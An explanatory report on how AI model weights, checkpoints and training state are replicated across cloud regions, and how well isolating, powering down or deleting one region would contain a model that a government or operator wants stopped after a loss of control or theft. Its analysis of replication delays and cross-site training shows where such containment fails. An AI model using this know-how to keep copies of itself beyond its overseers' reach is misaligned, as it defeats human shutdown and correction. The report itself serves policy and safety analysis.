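# Copies of AI models across cloud regions, and what isolating one region can achieve

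## What is copied, and what does isolating a region cut off?

Companies that offer large AI models often run the same model in more than one data center. Many of these data centers belong to cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power. A provider groups its data centers into regions, each serving one part of the world. The same model may serve users from regions in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, and the numbers that make it up can be identical in all three.

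A government may want to stop a model because it fears the system has escaped its operator's control, or an operator may want to stop one after finding intruders in its network. One response is regional isolation, which means cutting a region's or a data center's network links to the outside, though its machines may keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists targeted isolation and network segmentation among the measures for such an emergency. Even if the cut works perfectly, how well it contains the problem depends on what the region holds and how much of that, including the model itself, also exists elsewhere.

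### Regions and zones

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), builds each region out of at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power supply and network connections. The zones of a region are up to about 100 kilometers apart, far enough that one fire or flood should not reach two of them, but close enough that a database can write to both at once with a delay of a few milliseconds. Providers use these terms slightly differently. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) notes that some Microsoft regions have no zones.

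The boundary between regions is stronger. Each region runs largely on its own, so a fault in one should leave the others working. AWS's *Design approach* lists billing and account management among the few exceptions. What a customer creates in one AWS region exists only there unless the customer copies it to another region or uses a service that does, so a model stored in five regions is there because someone decided to put it there.

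Operators keep copies of a model in several regions for three common reasons. The first is durability, since with a distant copy, the model survives the loss of any one site. The second is latency, the delay before an answer arrives. AWS's *Regions and Zones* suggests choosing a region close to one's customers for this reason. The third is capacity. Chips for running AI are scarce, as the head of an AWS partner company complained in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), so an operator has reason to take them wherever they are available.

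### Weights and training state

A developer might serve a model with one trillion parameters from Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and weights are the values those numbers have after training. A trillion is a realistic size. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, lists several one-trillion-parameter models on the collection page for its *Kimi-K2* family (2025), and its newer models have 2.8 trillion parameters.

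Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a paper on saving the progress of training runs, count 2 bytes for each weight in the usual 16-bit format. For the example that gives:

10¹² parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹² bytes = 2 terabytes (TB)

A portable drive from an electronics shop holds that much. Real copies can be smaller, because developers compress weights by storing each one with fewer bits. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) puts the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 TB in 16-bit form, which matches the 2-byte rule, and at about 1.4 TB with 4 bits per weight. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of parameters and takes up 1.56 TB as a public download, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). That is roughly 0.56 bytes per parameter, so the 2 TB in the example is on the high side.

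Those 2 TB are enough to run the model. To produce an answer, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers, combining them with the weights at each step. This calculation needs no record of how training produced the weights. The operator also needs a program to carry it out, but these are small and often free. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* gives one command to install a serving program and another to start it with the model.

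The main obstacle is hardware. 问舟 points out that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running a model of that size. The chips on which Han and colleagues tested their system hold about 80 gigabytes each, so the example model would need about two dozen of them just to hold its weights. Newer chips hold more, and compression also reduces the number needed.

Training needs more than the weights. At each step the model processes a batch of data, and the training program computes a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates which way and how strongly a change in that parameter would affect the model's error. A component called the optimizer then makes the changes. The common optimizer Adam keeps two extra numbers for each parameter. Leaving out a small correction for the early steps, its rule for one parameter *w* with gradient *g* is:

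m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − ηm / (√v + ε)

Here *m* is a running average of past gradients and *v* is a running average of their squares. The developer fixes the other symbols in advance. β₁ and β₂ set how slowly older gradients lose weight in the averages, η sets the size of the steps, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages depend on the run's history, so nobody can work them out from *w* alone.

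Adam also works on a more precise copy of each weight, because a change can be so small that the 16-bit format would lose it. The precise copy and the two averages take 4 bytes each. Together with the 2-byte weight that makes the 14 bytes per parameter that Han and colleagues give for a full snapshot:

10¹² parameters × (2 + 4 + 4 + 4) bytes = 14 TB

This is the training state. Someone who has only the 2 TB of weights can still train the model further, but the optimizer has to start with empty averages, so the new run will diverge from the original. That difference matters to a developer halfway through an expensive run, but it may not matter to a thief who wants a working model or wants to adapt one to a new purpose.

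A checkpoint is a saved snapshot of a model during training, from which training can resume. Developers save checkpoints frequently because large training runs often fail. Han and colleagues cite a 54-day stretch of Meta's training of Llama 3 in which the job stopped 466 times, 419 of them because of unexpected failures. A full checkpoint of a large model usually consists of many pieces, one from each chip used in training. The checkpoint includes the model's weights, so anyone who collects all the pieces can also run the model.

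### Replicas, deployments and running work

A replica is one copy of a given set of weights, either stored on disk or loaded into the memory of chips. A serving deployment is a set of machines that has the weights loaded and answers requests. One region can hold many replicas. Suppose the developer keeps one stored copy in Frankfurt and loads it onto each of ten groups of two dozen chips, which share the incoming requests. Frankfurt then has one deployment and eleven replicas, and Virginia and Singapore have their own deployments and replicas. It doesn't matter which replica came first, because the developer could recover the whole model from any of them.

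The run state, meaning everything particular to one piece of running work, does differ from place to place. For a chat, it is mainly the conversation so far. For an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, it also includes the notes the agent keeps as its memory, its unfinished tasks, and the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that let it into other systems. The text of even a very long conversation takes up a few megabytes, while the weights take up two million. Run state changes from second to second, and each piece of it belongs to one job, so it is much more likely than the weights to exist in only one region.

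### Cutting links, cutting power, deleting data

Isolating Frankfurt requires closing every network path out of it. An AWS zone reaches the internet through two transit centers, where Amazon's network meets those of large internet carriers, and a private backbone links the regions to the rest of Amazon's network. Some customers also rent direct lines. The operator can unplug these cables or configure the routers to stop passing traffic. Isolating a single data center also requires disconnecting the dedicated fiber between the region's zones, because traffic could otherwise leave through a neighboring zone. All of these steps leave the power supply and the machines untouched.

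In October 2021, Facebook accidentally cut off all of its data centers. An engineer's command during routine maintenance took down every connection in the company's backbone, as Facebook (2021) explained in *More details about the Oct. 4 Facebook outage*. The servers that the rest of the internet uses to find Facebook kept working, but nobody could reach them. Individual data centers drew tens of megawatts less power than usual, presumably because no requests were arriving. Engineers also lost remote access and had to travel to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. The services came back when they restored the backbone. Deliberately cutting every connection to a region would also shut out the people who monitor and control its machines from elsewhere.

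Indirect evidence suggests that an ordinary cloud region would keep computing for hours at least after being isolated, then lose some functions as things such as credentials expired. AWS separates the systems that start, change and delete machines from the machines themselves, so a running machine can stay on, and even restart after a reboot, without those systems. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that during an outage in Virginia in October 2025, customers had trouble launching new machines for about fourteen hours, while machines launched before the trouble began stayed healthy. In some database clusters, however, credentials expired and the automatic system tried to replace the underlying machines, but the replacements could not start. The evidence is indirect because the outage came from a fault in the region's internal address records, and the region's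 links to the outside world stayed up.

AWS designed its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate system inside the European Union, to keep operating indefinitely if its connection to the rest of the world fails. This is a design goal, and only a long disconnection would really test it. Still, customers are paying for the ability to keep running while disconnected, which would make isolation a weak way to stop a model there.

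In the example, users outside Frankfurt would stop getting answers from the machines there. The weights would stay in the chips' memory, and any program inside the region that could reach the deployment could keep using it.

Cutting the power, by contrast, stops all computing and erases ordinary memory. When Iranian strikes hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, the fire department shut off both the electricity and the backup generators, according to a company statement in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Han and colleagues' system for training runs also sends full checkpoints to remote storage, because a power failure across a whole rack of machines erases every checkpoint held in memory there. In Frankfurt, a power cut would erase the ten replicas on chips and any run state that existed only in memory. The eleventh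 replica, on disk, would normally survive, and the operator could reload the chips from it when the power returned.

Deleting the model means erasing the stored replica, which by itself may not stop the deployment right away. Chips that have already loaded the weights do not need the file again until they restart. To remove the model from Frankfurt, the operator has to delete the file and shut down the deployment. If the region is cut off at the time, a person or program inside it has to delete the file.

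Physical destruction goes further than any of these, because it can make data unrecoverable. In September 2026, AWS said that it could not restore what customers had stored only in the zone where the fire department cut the power, or only in its Bahrain region (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Christian reports that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so the usual precaution of spreading work across the zones of one region failed. AWS told Haranas that most customers had resumed work in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach and copy. Christian adds that some could not do this because the law required them to keep their data inside the country.

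The developer in the example would fare better than many other cloud customers. If a strike leveled every data center in the Frankfurt region, the developer would lose chips, customers' unfinished work and eleven replicas of the weights, but it would still have the whole model in Virginia and Singapore.

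## How are stored weights copied between regions?

Copies like the developer's in Virginia and Singapore are often made through object storage, a cloud service that keeps whole files (objects) in named containers (buckets). Amazon's service is S3, Google's is Cloud Storage, and Microsoft's is Azure Blob Storage. The delay before a file reaches another region determines whether someone who isolates a region soon after training ends can do so while it still holds the only copy.

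### Inside the region, then beyond it

Suppose training ends in Virginia and the training program uploads the finished weights to storage there. Copying within the region is synchronous, meaning the service confirms the upload only after writing the data to several places. Standard S3 storage stores every object across at least three availability zones, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*. Google waits until the data is in at least two zones, according to Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*. Azure's zone-redundant storage waits until the data is in three zones. Azure's cheapest plan also makes three copies, but Microsoft does not guarantee that they will be in different zones.

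Copying to another region is normally asynchronous, meaning the service confirms the upload before it sends the data to the other region. This is partly because light in a fiber takes well over a tenth of a second to travel from Virginia to Singapore and back, and a program that waited that long after every small write would be very slow. Asynchronous copying also lets the first region keep accepting data when the long-distance link fails. Azure's geo-redundant storage sends the update to a partner region hundreds of miles away and again writes three copies there.

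The second region is always slightly behind the first. If Virginia fails at noon and the other region has everything up to 11:50, the last ten minutes of data are missing. Engineers call this gap the recovery point, or the recovery point objective (RPO) when they set a target for it. Azure displays a "last sync time" so customers can estimate how much data they would lose by switching regions in an emergency.

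The recovery point matters most for data that keeps changing, such as a customer database or the checkpoints of a training run. Finished weights don't change, so a complete copy in the second region never goes out of date, and the lag matters only just after the upload.

The copy has to be complete, though. Developers usually split a large model into many files, which can arrive at different times. Microsoft warns that after a disaster, the files in a folder at the second site may not match one another. A region that had received only 90 of a model's 100 files would lack some of the model's layers and could not run it. If someone had isolated Virginia rather than destroyed it, the other ten files would still be there, but they could not be copied out until the links were restored.

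### Published delays

All three providers offer ordinary copying between regions and a faster version at extra cost. The figures for Amazon come from AWS's *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects* and *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control*, and those for Azure's faster version from Microsoft's *Azure Storage Geo Priority Replication*.

| Service | Ordinary copying | Faster option |
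|---|---|---|
| Amazon S3 Cross-Region Replication | Most objects within 15 minutes, some up to 48 hours | 99.9% of objects within 15 minutes |
| Azure geo-redundant storage | Usually less than 15 minutes behind, without a guarantee | At most 15 minutes behind for 99% of the month |
| Google Cloud dual-region storage | Target of 99.9% of new objects within 1 hour and all within 12 hours | Target of all new objects within 15 minutes |

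The 15-minute guarantees from Amazon and Microsoft are poorly suited to large models because neither applies while a customer's data is being copied faster than 1 gigabit per second (Gbps), although AWS will raise that limit on request. At 1 Gbps, about 112 gigabytes can be copied in 15 minutes, roughly one-eighteenth of the example model's 2 TB. Copying continues when the guarantee doesn't apply, but without a guaranteed finish time. Google's faster option has the same 15-minute target regardless of object size.

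A copy can arrive late even when the provider guarantees its timing. Under AWS's *Amazon S3 Replication Time Control Feature Service Level Agreement*, customers get a credit toward future fees for the feature when fewer than 99.9% of the month's objects arrive within 15 minutes. The credit starts at 10% and reaches 100% when fewer than 95% arrive in that time.

### What the customer has to choose

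Standard S3 storage automatically copies data between zones within a region. To copy data between regions, the customer adds a rule to the source bucket and names the destination buckets. The rule covers only objects added afterwards. AWS's *Setting up live replication overview* notes that anything already in the bucket needs a separate batch job. A developer could switch on replication the day after uploading a model and wrongly assume that the model was in both regions.

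Azure customers must choose a level of redundancy when they create a storage account. If they choose geo-redundant storage, they get a partner region that Microsoft has fixed in advance. Google's customers choose a location for each bucket, and for a dual-region bucket they choose two regions. Google uses "default replication" to mean the ordinary speed of copying in buckets that span regions, so the term does not apply to single-region buckets.

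A copy in a second region may also be temporarily unusable. On Azure, unless the customer has already paid for read access, nobody can read the geo-redundant copy until the customer switches the account to the second region, which typically takes up to an hour. Until then, chips in the second region cannot load the weights, even if that region is healthy. The delay is short, however, and the customer can start the switch without help from the failed region.

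### How OpenAI moved its data

A developer can also order a copy directly instead of waiting for a background service. Two Microsoft managers, Vallery and Devaraju (2024), in *Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage*, described the procedure at a storage conference:

1. The customer's program lists the files to copy.
2. For each file, it creates a signed web address that gives limited access to the original.
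3. It sends the addresses to the destination's storage system, many at a time.
4. The destination fetches each file straight from the source's storage system.
5. It saves the data and confirms that the copy has succeeded.

The files don't pass through the computer that issues the copy command, so someone with the right credentials and an ordinary office connection could start moving terabytes between continents.

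Microsoft's private network carries the traffic. The slides describe splitting it over several paths, shifting peak traffic to quieter periods and using longer routes with spare capacity. They advertise "Multi-Tbps cross-region replication", meaning several thousand gigabits per second. This is presumably the network's total capacity for such copying, so a single model might not get all of it.

By the following spring, OpenAI had several supercomputers and smaller groups of chips in multiple Azure regions and used the same procedure to move data between them, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025). In that article, Sam Hopewell, who manages OpenAI's supercomputing storage team, said that "we can move data to any region and fully utilize our compute resources". The article is promotional and mainly covers training data and checkpoints.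 But the 2024 slides show finished weights in the same storage, between training and deployment, and Microsoft's *Azure Storage innovations* (2025) credits that storage with helping OpenAI both train and serve its models, so the weights probably don't need a slower route.

### From storage to the chips

Before a model can answer requests in a second region, its weights must be loaded from storage into the memory of chips there. *ShuntServe* (2026) describes a serving system in which each machine downloads only the part of the model that its own chips will hold and loads it directly onto them. The two dozen chips that hold one copy of the example model would fetch 2 TB in total, rather than 2 TB each.

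Some of the most detailed recent accounts of copying weights come from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights. The machines that make the attempts run the model much as a serving deployment does, and they need new weights every few minutes to tens of minutes. When they are far from the training machines, copying the weights can delay the whole process.

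*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, that sends each new version of the weights over the slow long-distance link only once. One group of chips in the remote data center fetches the new version over that link, and the other groups there then copy it from the first group over the fast local network. A central server tracks which machines have which version but stores no weights itself.

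The team tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model and two data centers, running four copies of the model in the second. When every copy fetched its own weights over the long link, the chips waited 7.8 seconds. With the new system, the first copy waited 2.5 seconds and the others 0.45 seconds. Each copy takes up about 20 gigabytes, so the first one arrived at roughly 64 Gbps, well short of the connection's rated 200 Gbps.

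Developers can also send only what has changed since the last version. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* describes a system in which the training cluster (a group of connected machines) publishes a complete copy of the weights, then small updates. Every other cluster downloads the same updates and rebuilds the current weights from them, without connecting directly to the training cluster. Fireworks AI can load the updates into a deployment that is already running.

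The savings are large because one step of reinforcement learning changes few of the weights. In the training runs behind *ROSE* (2026), more than 95% of the weights were identical from one step to the next, which the researchers attribute to training methods that keep the model from changing too much at once. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports updates up to about 100 times smaller than a full copy, with no loss of accuracy in the rebuilt weights. Baseten, a company that hosts models, measured an even bigger reduction on the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Its program compares the old and new files byte by byte and writes a zero wherever they match, because long runs of zeros compress very well. This reduced about 717 gibibytes (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte) to 1.55, cutting the transfer time over a slow 2 Gbps connection from 51 minutes to 7 seconds.

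Fireworks AI used its system for Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor. It quotes Federico Cassano as writing that the training ran on three and sometimes four clusters around the world. The newsletter Machine Learning at Scale reports that the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and that its weights went to Fireworks AI through ordinary S3 storage. So the weights of at least one model as large as the example have already moved between companies and continents in this way, repeatedly during training.

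### How soon can a second region have the model?

The minimum transfer time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. Storage sizes are in bytes and network speeds in bits, and a byte is 8 bits, so:

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

Copying the 2 TB of weights at 100 Gbps would take 16 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds. The table adds other speeds and the 14 TB of training state. Its middle row uses 100 TB a day, the average rate that Microsoft's *Priority replication for Azure Storage object replication* estimates for files that were already in storage when the customer set up copying.

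| Speed | Weights (2 TB) | Training state (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 4.4 hours | 31 hours |
| 2 Gbps | 2.2 hours | 15.6 hours |
| 100 TB a day (about 9.3 Gbps) | 29 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| 100 Gbps | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 19 minutes |
| 1,000 Gbps | 16 seconds | 1 minute 52 seconds |

A large developer that wants its finished model in a second region quickly can probably have it there within minutes. At the 64 Gbps that ByteDance's test achieved, copying the weights would take a little over four minutes. If the developer relies on a provider's background service, copying will probably take between 15 minutes and several hours, or a day or two at worst. The model stays in one region until somebody arranges to copy it.

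That leaves a government very little time to isolate the only copy. It would have to know when training was about to end and cut the links almost at once. This would still fail if the developer had been sending versions to other regions during training, because those regions would already have a nearly finished model.

### How unlikely is the loss of every copy?

Cloud providers rate their storage by durability, the chance that an object survives a given year. AWS and Google design for at least 99.999999999%, or "eleven nines". At that rate, a customer with 100 billion objects would lose about one a year. Microsoft gives eleven nines for its cheapest plan, twelve for copies spread across zones and sixteen for copies in two regions.

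Extra copies help so much because the chances multiply. If each of *n* copies has probability *q* of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, then:

probability of losing all copies = qⁿ

Suppose each region independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its copy in a given year. With copies in Virginia, Frankfurt and Singapore, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.001³, or one in a billion.

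However, copies may not fail independently. Three copies in one building can burn in the same fire, and Microsoft warns that a fire or flood could destroy every copy under its cheapest plan. Zones are farther apart, but the Iranian strikes on the Emirates still disabled two at once. A single fire or war is unlikely to damage regions on different continents, but those regions may run software with the same bug, or have the same administrator, whose stolen password would give access to all of them. If someone overwrites the weights with a corrupted file, replication will copy that file too, which is one reason S3 lets customers keep older versions.

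To account for this, let *c* be the probability that some shared cause destroys every copy within the year:

probability of losing all copies = c + (1 − c)qⁿ

If *c* is one in 100,000, the developer's risk is also about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the earlier answer. Adding seven more regions would barely change the risk, because *c* does not depend on the number of copies.

Microsoft's own figures are a reason for similar caution. Its two-region plan keeps copies with eleven nines of durability in each region, so the chance of losing both would be 1 in 10²² if the regions were fully independent. Microsoft promises only that the chance will be no higher than 1 in 10¹⁶, which is a million times greater. Two plausible reasons for the gap are shared causes of failure and the lag in copying, which leaves a newly written object in only one region for a while.

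The same arithmetic means that separate accidents in separate regions will almost never destroy every copy of a model. Removing the model requires a cause that affects every copy, such as an order from the developer to delete them all.

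## Does a model still in training exist in more than one region?

A model still in training changes at every step, roughly every 20 seconds in a very large run, and its full training state is seven times as large as the finished weights. Whether a second region holds a recent version depends on how the developer protects the run against failures and whether the run uses chips in several places.

### Training at one site

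Suppose the developer trains the trillion-parameter model entirely in Virginia. The everyday threat to the run is a broken chip or machine. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, estimate that a run on that many GPUs at Meta has a failure every 18 minutes. Developers therefore design their checkpoints mainly for quick recovery from small failures.

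TierCheck, the system of Han and colleagues, keeps checkpoints in three tiers:

1. Each machine keeps checkpoints in its own memory. If a program crashes but the machine is healthy, training resumes from there.
2. Each machine also sends copies to the memory of a neighbor in the same rack, the cabinet that holds several machines. If a machine dies, its replacement loads the neighbor's copy.
3. In the background, the machines send checkpoints to remote storage, which survives the loss of a whole rack.

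Full checkpoints are large, so TierCheck makes them only occasionally, for example every 100 steps. In between, it saves compressed gradients, keeping about 1% of the values for large blocks of parameters. These small updates reach the two nearby tiers first. To recover, TierCheck loads the last full checkpoint and runs the saved gradients through the optimizer again.

The neighbor is deliberately placed in the same rack because sending frequent copies between racks would be slower, and whole racks rarely fail. The case for keeping a copy in another region is even weaker, because that copy would be slower still to update and whole regions fail even less often than racks.

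"Remote" here only means outside the training machines. The team's tests used 16 chips and models of up to 40 billion parameters, and the remote storage was a system on a 400 Gbps network. A developer could instead use cloud object storage in the same region or another.

To guard against incomplete checkpoints, each process uploads its piece with a completion marker, and a coordinator marks the checkpoint as complete after finding all the markers. If the whole cluster fails during the upload, the newest checkpoint is lost and training restarts from the previous complete one.

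### How safe are the nearby copies?

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that protects the training state at every step. The system relies on data parallelism, a common arrangement in which several groups of chips each hold the whole model and process different data. If a machine fails, another group still has the same weights. The optimizer's numbers are more vulnerable because they are divided among the groups, with only one copy of each piece. PHOENIX therefore copies each piece to the memory of *k* other machines while training continues.

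When a machine fails, a spare replaces it, loading the weights from another group and the optimizer state from a backup. In tests on up to 512 chips, recovery took about 40 seconds and repeated at most one training step. The backups did not measurably slow training.

A piece disappears only if its owner and all *k* backups fail during the same step. Let *p* be the probability that one machine fails during a step, and assume that machines fail independently. The chance of losing a particular piece is then p^(k+1). With *D* pieces, the chance of losing at least one is no greater than the sum of their separate chances:

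P_loss ≤ D × p^(k+1)

Xie and colleagues take *p* to be about one in a million, based on Meta's failure rate. With 128 pieces and one backup each, the bound is 128 × 10⁻¹², or 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step. Over a run of 100,000 steps, the bound is 1.28 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 78,000. A second backup of each piece lowers the bound for the whole run to 1.28 × 10⁻¹¹.

A network switch or power supply shared by a piece and its backups can raise the risk, as a shared cause of failure does for copies in several regions. PHOENIX can place a piece and its backups under different switches, and the failure rate of a switch then replaces *p*. At an assumed rate of one in 10,000 per step, the bound for the run is 12.8% with one backup and about 0.001% with two.

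None of this protects against the loss of the region, because the owner and its backups are all inside it. With everything in Virginia, the newest training state may exist only there, however many machines hold a piece of it.

An older version may well exist elsewhere. Xie and colleagues cite a common practice of saving a persistent checkpoint every 100 steps, which at 20 seconds a step is about every 33 minutes. Sending each 14 TB checkpoint to Frankfurt before the next one is ready would take:

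14 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 2,000 seconds = 56 Gbps

A large developer can probably afford that, or can send a checkpoint once a day over a slower line. If it does either, isolating Virginia confines only the most recent part of the training.

### Training across buildings and states

A training run can also be too large for one building. Salpekar and colleagues describe a Meta cluster that spans several data center buildings close together. Messages between buildings take about 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so Meta keeps each complete copy of the model inside one building and exchanges only gradients between buildings. Several buildings therefore hold a current copy, but isolating the whole region would cut off all of them.

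Microsoft has linked sites much farther apart. Its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, is roughly 700 miles from its sister site in Wisconsin, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (June 2026) reported that Microsoft had finished the first data center there. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* gives land and electricity as the reasons for spreading the work out, and describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

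Distance alone is a manageable problem. Light in a fiber covers 700 miles and back in about 11 milliseconds, which is little compared with a 20-second step. The amount of data is harder. In ordinary data-parallel training, each step goes as follows:

1. Each site computes gradients from its own share of the data.
2. The sites exchange their gradients and average them.
3. Every site applies the same update, so the weights are identical again.

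The example model's 16-bit gradients total 2 TB per step. Sending them within 20 seconds would require 800 Gbps, about 14 times the rate needed for the half-hourly checkpoints. Microsoft has built network capacity for this kind of traffic. *multicluster training*, a collection of sourced notes, quotes the company's cloud chief, Scott Guthrie, as saying its AI network has a capacity of up to 400 terabits, presumably per second.

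If someone isolated Atlanta during such a job, gradients from Atlanta would stop reaching Wisconsin. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, explains in the company's article that one slow part holds up the entire job while the other chips sit idle. With ordinary synchronized software, the job would therefore stop until someone restarted it without Atlanta.

Better software can avoid the long stop. In Meta's system, when one copy of the model has a fault, it drops out and the others keep training. When it returns, it loads the current state from them and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed, which puts all the copies back in agreement. Salpekar and colleagues found that, on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%. They built the system for broken chips in nearby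 buildings, but a similar one could treat an isolated site as a failed copy. Microsoft has not disclosed whether jobs at the Fairwater sites can do this.

The unfinished model would survive in either case if each site held a complete copy. Google arranged its first Gemini model that way, with one copy in each group of 4,096 chips, according to *multicluster training*. A developer could instead split the layers between Wisconsin and Atlanta, so that neither site could run the model alone. The sites would then have to exchange data many times within each training step, which is a good reason to avoid this arrangement over long distances. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes another way to train across sites without a full copy at each. It is for models made up of many specialized parts, only a few of which process any one piece of text.

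Cutting the power in Atlanta would be more abrupt than cutting the network. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* says the company chose a site with a reliable electricity grid and left out the usual on-site generation and battery backup for the AI chips. If the grid supply stopped, most of the chips there would presumably stop too.

### How Decoupled DiLoCo works

Exchanging gradients at every step requires a very fast network and makes every site wait for the slowest. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a training method from Google DeepMind, lets sites work separately for a while before combining their results. A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research published its newest form in April 2026, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

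The method divides the chips into *M* groups, called learners. Each learner has its own complete copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. In the original DiLoCo, the learners stop every *H* steps to combine their work. If θ_old is the set of weights they last had in common and θ_m is what learner *m* has now, the calculation is:

Δ_m = θ_old − θ_m

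Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

OuterOpt is a second optimizer that treats the average change as if it were a gradient. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50 and four learners move it to 0.46, 0.48, 0.47 and 0.51. Subtracting each result from 0.50 gives 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, which average 0.02. The simplest outer optimizer subtracts that average from 0.50 to get 0.48, the mean of the four values. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which produces better models.

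Combining every *H* steps cuts the total traffic by a factor of *H*, but every learner still has to wait for the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait with a synchronizer, a program that holds the common version of the weights. The team divided the model into 24 fragments and handled one per step:

1. Each learner trains continuously and reports how many steps it has taken and how much data it has processed.
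2. The synchronizer waits until at least *K* learners have reported. If there is time to spare, it waits a little longer for others.
3. It fetches the fragment that is due from those learners and combines their changes, giving more weight to learners that have processed more data. A missing learner gets a weight of zero.
4. It applies the outer update to the fragment and sends the result to the learners, which overwrite their own version and continue.

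In most of the experiments *K* was 1, so the synchronizer could proceed with a single learner. In a test with eight learners on two generations of chips, setting *K* to 8 left the chips idle 16% of the time. Setting it to 1 kept them busy, but average scores on text tests fell from 54.4 to 51.4. Adding the extra waiting time raised the scores to 55.3 with no idle time.

A learner that drops out briefly can resume with its old weights, because the regular updates replace all 24 fragments within 24 steps. After a longer absence, it needs a fresh copy. It connects to the synchronizer, records the current point in training, and copies the weights and optimizer state from a healthy learner. During the transfer, it stores the updates it receives from the synchronizer, then applies them once the copy is complete. The system allows at most 24 synchronizer steps for this.

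The same procedure also adds new learners. The team simulated a daily cycle in which spare chips raised the number of learners from 4 to as many as 16 for part of the run. This cut training time by up to 38%. Each new learner must first receive the whole model, so using spare chips in another region puts a complete copy there, at least temporarily.

### Real runs and simulated failures

The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters across the United States, using one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. The network connections ran at 2 to 5 Gbps, according to the announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026). The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data center. Conventional data-parallel training over the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower, though the team calls this comparison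 somewhat contrived because a serious project would reserve more bandwidth.

That run is good evidence that training can continue across distant regions over modest connections, but weaker evidence for frontier models. The example model has about 83 times as many parameters as the one in that run, and one of its 24 fragments would be 83 gigabytes. Sending a fragment every 20 seconds would take about 33 Gbps in each direction. This is much more than the team used, but far less than the 800 Gbps needed to exchange gradients at every step.

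The best-known figures for surviving failures come from a simulation. The team assumed that each chip fails once a year on average, so a system with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. It then calculated the share of the chips' time that goes to useful training:

| Arrangement | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group that stops for every failure | 72% | 27% | 18% |
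| One group that can shrink and continue | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 4 learners | 96% | 82% | 73% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |

It is fairer to compare the 88% with 58% than with 27%, as Douillard does, because Google already has software that lets a single group continue with fewer chips. The advantage comes from limiting how many chips a failure interrupts. Each of the eight learners has 150,000 of the 1.2 million chips, and together they reach the same 88% as a single group of 150,000.

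The team used thousands of real chips. To test the effect on quality, it trained models while removing groups of chips on the simulated schedule. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for conventional training without failures. Douillard reports that training also continued when the team deliberately removed whole learners, which later rejoined. These tests support the claim that the method tolerates missing learners, but they were planned experiments, and the 12-billion-parameter run is not reported to have lost a region.

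### Isolating one site out of four

Suppose the developer trains the example model with four learners, in Virginia, Frankfurt, Singapore and Oregon, and *K* is 1. If a government isolates Frankfurt, the reports from there stop, the synchronizer gives that learner a weight of zero, and the other three continue with three-quarters of the chips. The same would happen if *K* were 2 or 3. If *K* were 4, the synchronizer would wait for Frankfurt and the shared updates would stop.

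Frankfurt would still have electricity, data, a complete set of weights and the optimizer's numbers. In the published algorithm, a learner never waits for the synchronizer, so this one could keep training alone and gradually diverge from the others. It would run past its scheduled end, because the signal to stop comes from the synchronizer's step count. In practice, its chips also depend on Pathways, Google's system for directing large jobs. If the program that drives the Frankfurt learner ran in another region, the learner would probably stop.

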